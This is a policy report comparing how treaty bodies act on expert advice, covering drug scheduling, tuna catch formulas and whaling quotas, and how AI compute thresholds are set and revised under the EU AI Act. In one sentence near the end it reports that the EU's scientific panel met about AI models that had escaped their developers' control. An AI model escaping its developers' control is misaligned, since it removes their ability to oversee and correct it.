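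The International Narcotics Control Board, a group of 13 experts who must be impartial and serve as individuals, has a more direct power. Each government sends the Board yearly estimates of the narcotic drugs its country needs, and these limit how much the country may make and import. If a government misses the deadline, the Board sets the estimates itself, as far as it can. The Board's estimates apply without a vote, so the trigger is fully automatic. It covers only one country at a time, and a government can avoid it by filing its own estimates, which is probably why governments accepted it.

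### Cannabis and coca leaf

In January 2019 WHO made eight recommendations on cannabis and related substances. The Commission put off the vote twice, and more than 600 experts from over 100 countries attended meetings to discuss the proposals. On 2 December 2020 it finally voted, as UNODC's *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances* (2020), a statement from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, sets out:

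| WHO's recommendation | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cannabis and its resin from Schedule IV of the 1961 convention | 27 | 25 | 1 |
| Add dronabinol, a form of the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, to Schedule I of the 1961 convention | 23 | 28 | 2 |
| Remove extracts and tinctures of cannabis from Schedule I | 24 | 27 | 2 |
| Exempt preparations that are mostly cannabidiol and contain at most 0.2% of the psychoactive compound | 6 | 43 | 4 |

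Only the first recommendation passed. The remaining ones depended on the recommendation about dronabinol, so they failed when it did. Cannabis stayed in Schedule I, so most of the controls on it remained.

Schedule IV is for drugs that are particularly liable to abuse and have no substantial therapeutic advantages to offset the risk. Whether a drug fits that description is largely a medical question, yet 25 governments voted against WHO's answer. Governments rejected the recommendation containing a 0.2% limit by the widest margin. They had better grounds for objecting to that one, because such a limit is partly a choice about what inspectors and courts can enforce.

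The review of coca leaf raised the opposite problem, because the experts settled a question that was at least partly legal. People in the Andes have chewed coca leaf for millennia, and it has been in Schedule I since 1961. Bolivia asked for the review in 2023, with Colombia's support. In October 2025, WHO's expert committee concluded that chewing the leaf or drinking it as tea did not appear to pose a particularly serious risk to public health. But it recommended keeping the leaf in Schedule I because it is "convertible" into cocaine.

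The 1961 convention doesn't define "convertible". WHO guidance calls a substance convertible if an illegal manufacturer could easily and profitably transform it into a controlled drug. The committee acknowledged that making cocaine from coca leaf is, chemically, extraction rather than conversion, because the leaf already contains cocaine. It decided that the guidance covered extraction too.

Martin Jelsma and John Walsh, who work for groups that campaign for drug policy reform, dispute this in *Coca review denouement*. They argue that "convertible" refers to chemicals whose molecules are changed to make a drug, and that WHO had never applied the word to a plant in its earlier reviews of khat, kratom or cannabis. They add that the treaty's separate controls on growing coca would remain even if the leaf left the schedules. By their estimate, a trafficker would need about 700,000 coca tea bags,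 costing almost $90,000, to extract a kilogram of cocaine that sells wholesale in Europe for around $20,000.

That calculation is a good argument about tea bags but not about sacks of leaf near the fields, where a tonne of fresh leaves yields about 1.4 kilograms of cocaine base, so WHO had reason to worry about the leaf. But whether extraction counts as conversion is a legal question, which pharmacologists have no special skill in answering. At a public discussion in December 2025, recorded in CND Blog's *Interactive dialogue on the WHO ECDD recommendations following the critical review* (2025), the US delegate asked whether the committee had received legal advice. WHO officials replied that it had, from WHO's own lawyers, the UN drugs office and the narcotics board. One of the officials, Deus Mubangizi, also appealed to the "spirit of the law".

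The Commission didn't vote on coca leaf at its March 2026 meeting because WHO had proposed no change (WHO, 2026). A committee of 14 experts had in effect settled the matter, leaving Bolivia and Colombia with nothing to put to a vote. At the same meeting, the Commission accepted WHO's advice to control two synthetic opioids and a synthetic cannabinoid. None of the three had a recognised medical use, so few governments had a reason to object, as with methoxychlor.

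### A formula for southern bluefin tuna

Fisheries commissions have gone further towards automatic rules. Eight members, including Japan, Australia and Indonesia, share the catch of southern bluefin tuna, a valuable fish that breeds slowly. Since 2011 their commission has used a management procedure, a rule that turns survey data into a catch limit and is tested in advance on simulated fish populations. The current version, the Cape Town Procedure, dates from 2019 and is designed to give at least a 50% chance of rebuilding the stock to 30% of its original reproductive output by 2035.

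The procedure uses three kinds of data. Scientists take DNA from two-year-old fish, release them and look for them in later catches to estimate the number of young tuna. They measure how many fish Japanese longline boats catch for a given amount of fishing. They also search DNA samples for parent–offspring and half-sibling pairs. The fewer pairs they find among a given number of samples, the larger the adult population must be. By 2025 they had found 119 parent–offspring pairs in 197 million comparisons.

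Hillary, Preece and Davies (2025), in *Running the Cape Town Procedure for 2025*, show how these data produced the recommended limit for 2027–2029:

| Data | Value in 2025 | Values that leave the limit unchanged | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of two-year-old fish | 1.83 million | 1 million to 2.6 million | Multiply by 1 |
| Index of Japanese catch rates | 1.99 | 0.45 to 1.42 | Add 0.36132 |
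| Trend in adult fish | Slightly above the growth required | Exactly the growth required | Add 0.00841 |

The catch-rate index was about 40% above the top of its range, and while the stock is rebuilding the formula counts nine-tenths of that excess, or roughly 0.36. The existing limit was 20,647 tonnes a year, so the calculation was:

20,647 × (1 + 0.36132 + 0.00841) × 1 ≈ 28,281 tonnes

That would have been an increase of more than 7,600 tonnes. But the procedure also caps any change at 3,000 tonnes, so the result was 23,647 tonnes.

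Governments still had to adopt the new limit. Under the commission's rules, the procedure "shall be used to guide" the limit, according to CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2025), a paper by the tuna commission's secretariat. Governments were due to set the limit in October 2025 but put it off for a year. They were arguing over how to divide the total, not over the total itself, Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share* (2025) reported. Indonesia would get 1,366 tonnes of the new limit, or under 6%, while Japan and Australia would each get 8,408. In 2026 the members adopted a limit of 23,647 tonnes and agreed on the shares. The delay did no harm, because the old limit ran until the end of 2026.

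The stock is recovering. The 2026 assessment put it at 28% of its original reproductive output, up from 23% in 2023, and the scientists now expect it to reach the 30% target by 2028, seven years early, according to CCSBT. Fishing pressure is about 55% of the level that would produce the largest sustainable catch. Southern bluefin is still the only major tuna species listed as endangered, though. The formula also isn't the only reason for the recovery, since governments had already cut catches before they adopted the first procedure, and young fish may also have survived unusually well.

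Countries can also exceed a limit set by a formula. CCSBT (2025) reports that Indonesia caught more than its allowance in both its 2019 and 2020 seasons and had to make up the excess by catching about 91 tonnes less than its allowance each year until 2026.

Other tuna commissions are adopting similar rules. The Atlantic commission agreed on a management procedure for western skipjack that sets a catch limit of 30,844 tonnes a year for 2026–2028, according to ICCAT (2025).

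### Renewing limits for Indigenous whaling

The whaling commission's limits for Indigenous subsistence hunts used to expire every few years, and renewing them took a three-fourths vote. Wider disputes within the commission could therefore block a renewal. In 2012, for example, governments renewed the limits for several communities but refused Greenland's.

In 2018 the commission added a renewal rule to its Schedule. As the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule to the International Convention* sets out, the limits for a stock continue for another six years if three conditions hold:

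1. The Scientific Committee advises, in 2024 and every six years after that, that the limits will not harm the stock.
2. No country whose communities rely on the stock asks for a different limit based on their needs.
3. The commission determines that the country has kept to an agreed timetable and that the hunt is continuing as before.

Renewal isn't fully automatic, because the third condition still requires governments to make a finding. But they don't have to amend the Schedule, so a minority of just over a quarter should no longer be able to end a hunt. Some governments and campaigners objected to an earlier draft that would have renewed the limits without these checks. The compromise still worried the conservation group WWF. Its representative told AFP, in a report carried by Digital Journal, that the compromise allowed renewal "without establishing how any concerns or questions will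 be addressed".

The first renewal came in Lima in September 2024. The scientists advised that none of the existing limits would harm the stocks. Gray whales had been dying in unusual numbers in the eastern North Pacific, so the subcommittee on Indigenous whaling considered the effect on the formula used for the gray whale hunt and determined that the die-off had ended. Governments then agreed by consensus that the hunts had met the conditions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The acting chair, Nick Gales, recalled how difficult the 2018 negotiations had been and said the decision showed that trust had been established. The renewed limit for bowhead whales, which Alaskan communities hunt, is 392 for 2026–2031, according to The Arctic Sounder (2024).

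The hunters had been spared a vote like the one held three days later, when the proposed South Atlantic whale sanctuary failed because its 40 votes to 14, or 74%, fell just short of the required three-quarters majority.

This first test was easy, though, because the scientists found no harm, nobody wanted a different limit, and most anti-whaling governments accept subsistence hunting. If the gray whale die-off had continued, the commission would have had to decide how much doubt about a stock is enough to stop a renewal. The three conditions give little guidance on that.

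### Where the lobbying goes

Automatic rules are attractive mainly because they give governments fewer chances to stall. WHO's cannabis recommendations took almost two years to reach a vote, whereas the tuna formula produced a total on schedule and hardly anyone disputed it. Governments can also agree on a formula more easily before they know whom it will hurt.

But since 2011 the southern bluefin tuna procedure has either raised the catch limit or left it unchanged, so no government has had to accept a cut because of it. The whaling commission's 1970s formula did lead to cuts, and delegations soon disputed its inputs. The tuna procedure is much better designed, because scientists tested it against bad data first, but it's unclear whether governments would follow it as readily if it cut their catch by a third.

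Lobbying continues after governments adopt a formula, but some of it shifts to the formula itself. Talks on Pacific bluefin tuna deadlocked in July 2026, and governments agreed only in August on a method for setting catch limits in the eastern and western Pacific, according to AgNavigator's *Tuna talks progress* (2026). The agreement raised the total catch limit by about 18%, which presumably made it easier to reach.

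A country could also manipulate the data behind a finding. Almost the whole increase for southern bluefin came from the catch rates of Japanese boats, and Japan has more than a third of the quota. In 2006 a review of Japanese fish markets suggested that Japan had under-reported its southern bluefin catches for years. Nobody has shown anything similar about the current data, but in 2025 the scientific committee recorded concerns about how it had evaluated the catch-rate index before agreeing to use it. The other two data sources rely on DNA and are harder to manipulate. The cap also reduces the effect of any one bad data series. Without it, the catch limit would have risen by 37%.

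The choice of experts also matters more, because governments have fewer chances to correct them later. Jelsma and Walsh report that WHO excluded anyone from the Andes or with previous expertise on coca from the committee that reviewed the leaf, because it thought they might have preconceived opinions. The ozone panel instead includes people with strong views and tries to balance them. WHO's approach is hard to defend for a committee whose recommendation could settle the matter without a vote.

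Some questions don't suit a formula. The tuna commission could use one because its members agreed on an aim and could measure progress towards it. The whaling commission's members don't agree on an aim, so their formula for commercial catches goes unused. A formula also couldn't have decided which farmers needed chlorpyrifos.

Even a good formula needs an escape clause, because it can't be tested against every situation. Every year, scientists at the tuna commission (CCSBT) check for "exceptional circumstances", meaning data or conditions that differ substantially from those in their simulations. They found some in 2025, because of a change to the gene-tagging programme and doubt about its future, and in 2026, because of an extremely high catch rate the previous year. Both times they judged that the limit could stand. CCSBT attributes the second decision to the positive trend in catch rates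 and the low risk to the stock.

Governments can misuse an escape clause by invoking it whenever they dislike a result. The tuna commission reduces that risk by having scientists look for exceptional circumstances, under written guidelines, before governments decide what to do. The whaling commission's renewal rule has no such clause for problems that appear between the six-yearly reviews, so governments that wanted to lower a limit early would have to amend the Schedule.

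## Why do governments follow some expert panels and not others?

Governments tend to follow expert panels when the experts agree and acting on the advice is affordable. Researchers disagree about which matters more, and nobody has shown how much the panel's design adds. The ozone treaty had scientific agreement, available substitutes and well-organised panels, so its success fits almost every theory.

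### Experts who persuade

In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a collection of case studies, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) attributes experts' influence on governments to "epistemic communities". These are networks of professionals who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Chemists wouldn't qualify if they agreed on why the ozone layer was thinning but not on whether anyone should act.

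Governments turn to such a network of experts because they are uncertain. A minister who doesn't understand a problem can't tell what the country's interests are, so the experts' interpretation helps to define those interests. Some of the experts may then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, which keeps their views influential after the initial alarm has passed. Haas thinks this process often needs a crisis to start it.

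The theory predicts that governments will listen to experts most when a problem is new and poorly understood, when the experts agree, and when members of the network hold official posts. If the experts are divided, politics is likely to decide the outcome. Haas also accepts that the international balance of power limits what any network can achieve.

The case studies compared policymakers' beliefs and actions over time and between countries with and without active experts. Haas counts both ozone and whaling among the cases in which experts shaped the debate. In whaling, experts influenced how governments set catch limits more than the limits themselves. John Ikenberry found that, in the economic settlement after the Second World War, experts could agree only on matters removed from the main political fights.

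Cross (2013) complained in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most later research had looked only at scientists and at single cases. A single case can show that governments did what experts urged, but it's much harder to show that they wouldn't have done it anyway.

### Credible, relevant and legitimate advice

*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (David Cash and colleagues, 2003) argues that advice is more likely to work if its users find it credible, salient and legitimate. Credible advice rests on sound science. Salient advice is relevant to a decision. Legitimate advice comes from a fair process that considered the concerns of the people affected.

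Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) emphasise in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* that salience, credibility and legitimacy are judgements by an audience, so the same report can succeed in one country and fail in another. They regard all three as necessary but not sufficient. Steps that improve one can also damage another. For instance, reserving seats for every region may make a panel more legitimate but leave it short of specialists.

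On this view, governments will ignore a panel if they think its question is irrelevant, its evidence weak or its procedure unfair. The case studies that Clark and colleagues introduce give this mixed support. One examines why global assessments of climate change and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in developed countries, which fits the theory. But another found that acid rain assessments gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe largely because of political changes there rather than changes in the assessments. A third concerns assessments of persistent organic pollutants that had a significant influence on global negotiations even though they focused on Europe and North America, which gave governments elsewhere an obvious reason to call the process unfair.

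Clark and colleagues say they were exploring propositions, not testing hypotheses. A test would have to measure what governments thought of a panel before they decided whether to follow it. Otherwise, a researcher can always conclude that rejected advice must have lacked legitimacy. At the whaling commission's 1964 meeting, hardly anyone disputed the experts' findings, but the countries with fleets still voted against a large cut in catches. That fits the claim that the three qualities aren't sufficient, but it doesn't show what else governments need.

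### Independence and involvement

A group of mostly Norwegian researchers has studied how close scientists should be to policymakers. In a book published in 2000, they compared the treaties and institutions for whaling, climate, ozone, acid rain and the North Sea, and asked how far policymakers had followed scientific advice. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* (Andresen, Baral and colleagues, 2018) updates the comparison and adds biodiversity.

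One argument is that scientists need independence while they produce findings, and involvement with policymakers while they turn those findings into advice. Rich countries tend to value the independence. Many governments in the Global South see "autonomous" science as something rich countries do for their own benefit, and want some political control at the end. The UN's climate panel combines independence and involvement: scientists write the reports and review them twice, then government representatives go through the summary in detail. The more governments disagree about a problem, the more involvement they will probably need before they accept a panel's findings.

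Andresen and colleagues conclude that a panel's design is "seldom decisive". Emissions kept rising even though the climate panel is elaborately organised. Scientists also agreed that the loss of biodiversity was severe, but governments did far too little about it. Ozone was the only global case in which decisions followed the advice. They argue that this was mainly because ozone was a "benign" problem, with few producers and readily available substitutes, whereas climate change was "malign" because it set powerful interests against one another.

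A problem is easier to call benign once governments have solved it. Andresen and colleagues also count the ozone panels' consensus among the things that made the ozone problem benign. If that is right, the panels deserve some of the credit that Andresen and colleagues give to the nature of the problem.

### The cost of acting

The rival explanation starts from what each country stands to gain or lose. *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 1994) sorts countries by how badly a problem would harm them and how much it would cost them to act. Countries facing serious harm and low costs push for strict rules, while those facing little harm and high costs resist them. Countries where both are high fall in between, and those where both are low are bystanders.

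This explanation predicts that a government will change its position when cheaper technology arrives, even if the experts have found nothing new. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested it on the ozone and European acid rain agreements. Several countries behaved as expected, but two important ones didn't fit well. West Germany was expected to resist reductions and the United States to take an intermediate position, yet both supported large reductions by the end of the negotiations. Persuasion by scientists could explain their support, but so could pressure from voters or a change in industry's position.

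Costs and expert advice partly overlap as explanations, because governments often learn from experts what a measure will cost. The ozone treaty's first technology reviewers, for example, changed what governments believed a CFC phase-out would involve. A panel that finds a cheap substitute both lowers the cost of acting and gives persuasive advice.

### Two databases of treaties

There is no shortage of panels to compare. More than 32 international science advisory panels work on the environment, according to Haas (2018), in *Preserving the epistemic authority of science in world politics*. The largest comparisons, though, look at whole treaties. Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011), in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, combined two databases, both of which include ozone and whaling:

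| | Oslo-Seattle Project | International Regimes Database |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties or similar arrangements | 14 | 23 |
| Cases, after splitting them into parts and periods | 44, of which 37 were usable | 92, most of them coded by two experts |
| Main measures of success | Change in behaviour; how far the result came to the best possible for all parties | Compliance; how far the problem improved |

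In both projects, experts on each treaty used their knowledge of it to assign scores. The Oslo-Seattle coders had to compare what happened with what would have happened without the treaty, and also rated from 1 to 4 how malign the parties thought the problem was.

Treaties did worse in both databases when people understood the problem poorly. In the Oslo-Seattle data, the average correlation between poor understanding and change in behaviour was −0.36, after controlling for other factors one at a time. The figure for political conflict was about −0.1. In the other database, the difference between the two obstacles was smaller. Treaties did especially badly when a problem was both contentious and poorly understood. The odds of a significant improvement in behaviour were 19 to 1 when a capable institution dealt with a well-understood problem that wasn't malign, and 1 to 8 when a weak institution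 faced a malign and poorly understood one.

Breitmeier and colleagues also looked for combinations of conditions associated with treaty success. A solid knowledge base was part of every combination they found in one database and all but one in the other. But treaties often failed even when people understood the problem well.

Science appears more influential in these results than in the work of Andresen and colleagues, who consider political conflict much more important than gaps in knowledge. The difference may come from the choice of cases. Andresen and colleagues mostly discuss four global treaties, two of which deal with exceptionally hard problems, while the databases include many regional agreements on rivers, seas and fisheries.

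The databases are limited in a more basic way for anyone designing an expert panel, because they measure whether a treaty worked rather than whether governments followed advice. Andresen and colleagues note, for example, that the whaling commission scores high if its purpose is what the anti-whaling majority wants, and low if its purpose is an orderly, science-based whaling industry. The statistical models also have no separate variable for who sits on a panel or how independent its members are.

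The Oslo-Seattle data offer only indirect evidence on this question. They include a score for how much a treaty improved knowledge of its problem, which correlated strongly (0.59) with change in behaviour. But governments that already intend to act may also pay for more research, so the causation could run the other way. The researchers' models also predicted improvements within a treaty over time fairly well but missed every decline, so they wouldn't have been much help in predicting when a commission would stop listening to its scientists.

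### Ozone and whaling side by side

Governments followed the experts when they decided in London to phase out CFCs, but not when they voted on Antarctic whaling in 1964.

| Possible reason | CFCs, 1990 | Antarctic whaling, 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Strong | Strong |
| Substitutes | CFC makers had replacements to sell | Other oils could replace whale oil, but whaling companies didn't sell them |
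| Producers | A small number of chemical companies | Fleets from a handful of countries |
| Money for poorer states | A new fund | None |
| Expert advice | Permanent panels that included industry experts | Outside specialists, brought in to help a committee of government appointees |
| Ways to avoid a new limit | None, once adopted | A formal objection |

The ozone and whaling cases both had strong evidence and few producers, so neither factor alone can explain why the outcomes differed. Four differences remain, and two cases are too few to show how much each contributed. The fund for developing countries is probably the easiest to set aside, at least in explaining how rich countries voted. It helped bring China and India into the ozone treaty, but a similar fund would not have helped the main opponents of a whaling cut.

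Substitutes look like the best remaining explanation, because they changed what the companies wanted. DuPont could expect to profit from a phase-out, while a whaling company could only lose its catch. But cost doesn't explain why the whaling commission later refused to use its scientists' formula, since most members did no whaling by then. Many of them objected to whaling itself, and Andresen and colleagues conclude that science has little influence when values conflict strongly.

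### What design can take credit for

Comparisons within a treaty, or between closely related treaties, are more informative because fewer factors differ. The Stockholm Convention's review committee assessed methoxychlor and chlorpyrifos under the same rules, so its design can't explain why governments added exemptions only for chlorpyrifos. The number of farmers who still depended on chlorpyrifos can explain the difference.

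The chlorpyrifos dispute also provides some evidence that rules matter. A single objection blocked the insecticide's listing under the Rotterdam Convention, even though that treaty is less demanding and listing there should have been easier if cost alone decided. Methyl bromide provides similar but weaker evidence, because the uses that needed yearly exemptions were also easier to replace.

In each of these cases, governments followed the panel because of the rules for acting on its findings, not because of its make-up. The record has no equally good comparison for the effect of regional seats, industry members or conflict-of-interest rules. The closest is the whaling commission's use of outside experts in the early 1960s, which improved the advice but didn't persuade the whaling countries.

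Studying more treaties won't by itself show why governments follow some panels and not others, because governments already know what problem they face when they choose a panel's design. Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, points out that when the science is uncertain, governments are slower to change their behaviour but give scientists a more central place in the treaty. A simple comparison could therefore make elaborate scientific bodies look useless. Andresen and colleagues observe that panels get more autonomy where there is less political conflict, so a comparison could also make independence look effective even if it made no difference.

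Mitchell recommends comparing treaties that deal with nearly the same problem. High-seas tuna is a good candidate because, when Mitchell wrote, six multilateral agreements were in force for similar fish, caught by similar fleets for a world market. If all six have a scientific committee, the useful comparison is between kinds of committee.

Researchers could measure the gap between the catch scientists advised and the limit governments set, before and after a commission changed how it takes advice. They would need to record whether members had agreed on a long-term aim for each stock. Without one, uncertainty in the scientists' advice often leads to long negotiations over catch limits, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *How the International Community Regulates Fisheries Across the Ocean* (2025). Researchers would also have to check whether commissions tried a new procedure first on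 the stocks where it would hurt least. The best cases to study would be those where the timing of the change depended on something unrelated to politics, such as when the scientists finished their simulations.

Researchers could do a smaller study using the Stockholm committee's record. Governments have accepted all its recommended listings, so researchers can't use the number of listings to test competing theories. The number of exemptions that governments added to the committee's list varies much more. Researchers could compare that number with how many countries still used each chemical, and with whether the committee reached its recommendation by consensus or by vote.

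## How are AI compute thresholds updated now?

Governments have rarely updated their AI compute thresholds. In the EU, a general-purpose AI model counts as a possible "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Lawmakers chose that number in 2023. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change it without a new law but had not done so by July 2026. California requires a yearly review of a similar number, but only its legislature can change it. An expert finding cannot change the threshold by itself in either place.

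### Why regulators count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. For scale, an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. About 1,000 of them running at full speed for a year would reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

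Regulators would rather measure how dangerous a model is than how much compute is used to train it, but nobody can test a model before it is trained. Tests of trained models are also unreliable, because small changes in a question's wording can change the result.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is the best available substitute for measuring a model's risk directly. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, in a regular pattern that researchers call scaling laws, and more capable models can do more harm. A developer can estimate the total compute before training starts, and the company that supplies the computers can check that figure without learning trade secrets. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts most universities and small companies.

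They recommend using the threshold only as a first filter. A developer that crosses it should have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results should determine which safeguards the model needs.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor *g* each year. To keep catching the same capability, a threshold *T* must fall after *t* years to:

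*T* ÷ *g*ᵗ

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed halves roughly every eight months, with a plausible range of about five to 14 months. A year contains one and a half periods of eight months, so *g* is 2 to the power of 1.5, or about 2.8. For a threshold that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, this gives:

| Compute needed halves every | *g* | Threshold after one year | Threshold after four years |
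|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.3 × 10²³ |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²² |

Under the middle estimate, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of 64 over four years. If it stayed at 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could stay just below it and still build a model that would have taken 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP four years earlier. The EU's threshold is about three years old, so the same formula would put it at roughly 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP today.

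The eight-month estimate comes from models built up to 2023, and *g* may well be higher now. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of the four measures it examined. It attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. If *g* were 10, the threshold would have to fall to 10²¹ in four years. Five or six A100 chips can do that much arithmetic in a week, and no regulator could track everyone who owns that many.

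A fixed threshold also covers more models every year, because developers keep spending more on training. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fourfold a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, a regulator who wanted to cover only the most advanced models would have to raise a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by a factor of 256 over four years, to about 2.6 × 10²⁷.

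After four years, a threshold meant to cover only the leading models would need to be about 16,000 times higher than one meant to cover a fixed level of capability. Experts can estimate *g*, but they can't decide which of these a rule should cover. Heim and Koessler also give reasons for lowering a threshold more slowly than the formula implies, or even raising it. For example, AI may turn out to help cyber defenders more than attackers, or tests may show that models just above the threshold are harmless.

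### What the formula misses

A single value of *g* may not exist. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured progress came from methods that save a larger share of compute the more a developer uses. Two such changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If so, small developers have gained less than average, and a threshold lowered by the formula would catch weaker models than intended.

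The formula also covers only training. A developer can make a finished model perform better by letting it do more computation on each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, warns that this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as models above it. Regulators could also count the compute used to run a model, but whether it crossed the threshold would then depend on what each customer did with it. Extra computation helps only up to a point, since an old model given 100,000 times more compute per question might not be able to use most of it.

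Developers also improve models after the main training run, for instance by training them further on selected examples. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that this can improve a model as much as five to 20 times more training compute would. They would still exclude this later work from the compute count, because it usually took only about 1% as much compute as the main run and developers repeat it many times on the same model. The EU's law instead counts all computation meant to improve the model before release. That approach looks better now, because developers of reasoning models put much more compute into later training than was usual in 2024.

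Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, is harder to deal with. The small model can end up with similar abilities for far less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that it may stay below the threshold.

A sudden jump in progress would make any schedule of cuts fixed in advance too slow. Suppose a regulator set *g* at 2.8 and scheduled four years of cuts. If a new training method then reduced the compute needed tenfold, on top of the expected progress, the threshold would be ten times too high until someone revised the schedule.

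### How the EU can change its number

Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission, test their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The threshold creates a presumption, so a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

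The number itself can change in four steps:

1. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, monitors the technology.
2. The Commission drafts a delegated act, a measure that changes details of a law under powers the lawmakers have given it. It consults experts from the member states.
3. It adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. They have three months to object and can extend this by another three.
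4. If neither objects, the change takes effect throughout the EU. An objection from either one blocks it, but requires a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments.

As with the Stockholm Convention's lists, not objecting counts as consent. But no EU government can opt out on its own, so in theory this is one of the quicker ways to change a technical limit that binds many countries.

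*Article 51*, published online by the European Commission, requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but sets no date for a review. It also doesn't settle whether the threshold should go up or down. The article gives algorithmic improvements as a reason for change, which suggests a lower number. Yet the law defines the relevant capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which suggests a number that rises with them. The Commission seems to favour a rising threshold, since its guidance describes the purpose of updates as continuing to "single out the most advanced models".

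The article's other example, more efficient hardware, may rest on a misunderstanding. Heim and Koessler explain that better chips make 10²⁵ FLOP cheaper, so more developers can afford it, but don't change what a model trained with that much compute can do.

The Commission can change a lower threshold more freely. The European Commission (2025) guidelines treat 10²³ FLOP of training compute as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and an annex explains how to count it. Guidelines aren't binding law, and the Commission can revise them without giving Parliament or the Council time to object.

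### The EU's scientific panel

The EU law also created a scientific panel, which advises the AI Office on which models pose systemic risks and how to test them. The panel has no formal role in changing the threshold. The Commission can ask for the panel's view on a change, but doesn't have to wait for it or follow it.

The Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. They serve in a personal capacity, and most are academics. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës. Other members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. No country can have more than three members, and at least 80% must come from the EU and a few closely associated countries. Ten members come from elsewhere, including China, Egypt and the United States, according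 to the nationalities on the European Commission's list.

The panel is stricter about industry ties than the ozone treaty's technology panel, which includes employees of chemical companies. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), members can't have conflicts of interest involving AI providers, and each must publish a declaration of interests. That makes the panel easier to trust, but most people who know how much compute the newest models took work for those providers. If a third of its members agree, the panel can seek this information by asking the Commission to demand documents from a company, though the AI Office may refuse the request.

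The scientific panel's main power is the "qualified alert". By a simple majority, it can warn the AI Office that it suspects a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Article 90 of the EU AI Act requires the panel to give its reasons. The Commission may then investigate, but doesn't have to. An investigation could lead it to designate the model as posing systemic risk, which would bring the extra duties.

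Alerts could partly make up for an outdated threshold, because the panel can flag a capable model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. But each alert covers only one model, and the panel has to notice that model even though its developer had no duty to report it.

The panel has spent its first months mostly on incidents. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models that had escaped their developers' control, and then contributed questions for the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. On 23 November it met in person for the first time and planned work on testing, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* mentions neither an alert nor work on the compute threshold.

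### Why the EU's threshold hasn't moved

There has been no shortage of requests to change it. In July 2025 France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, as the journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported. Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption. (The law already lets companies make that argument, so they presumably wanted a clearer or easier procedure.)

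That October, a study for the Commission's research centre proposed regular reviews of the threshold, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups (Erben, Negele and colleagues, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). An internal Commission note then listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

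By April 2026 the Commission hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although observers expected tens of models to cross it within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The version of the law dated 27 July 2026, days before the Commission could start enforcing these rules, still set the threshold at 10²⁵.

A quick procedure for changing the threshold doesn't guarantee quick updates. The Montreal Protocol requires an assessment every four years, and governments have to discuss the results, but nothing requires the Commission to decide whether to change or keep its threshold. There is a case for leaving it unchanged for a while, because companies need to know in advance which rules will apply to them.

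### Who can change the number in the United States?

American rules have mostly used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, but they differ in who may revise it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and California's bill SB 1047 delegated updates to officials. California's later law, SB 53, keeps the decision with the legislature.

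| Rule | Who can change the number | Review |
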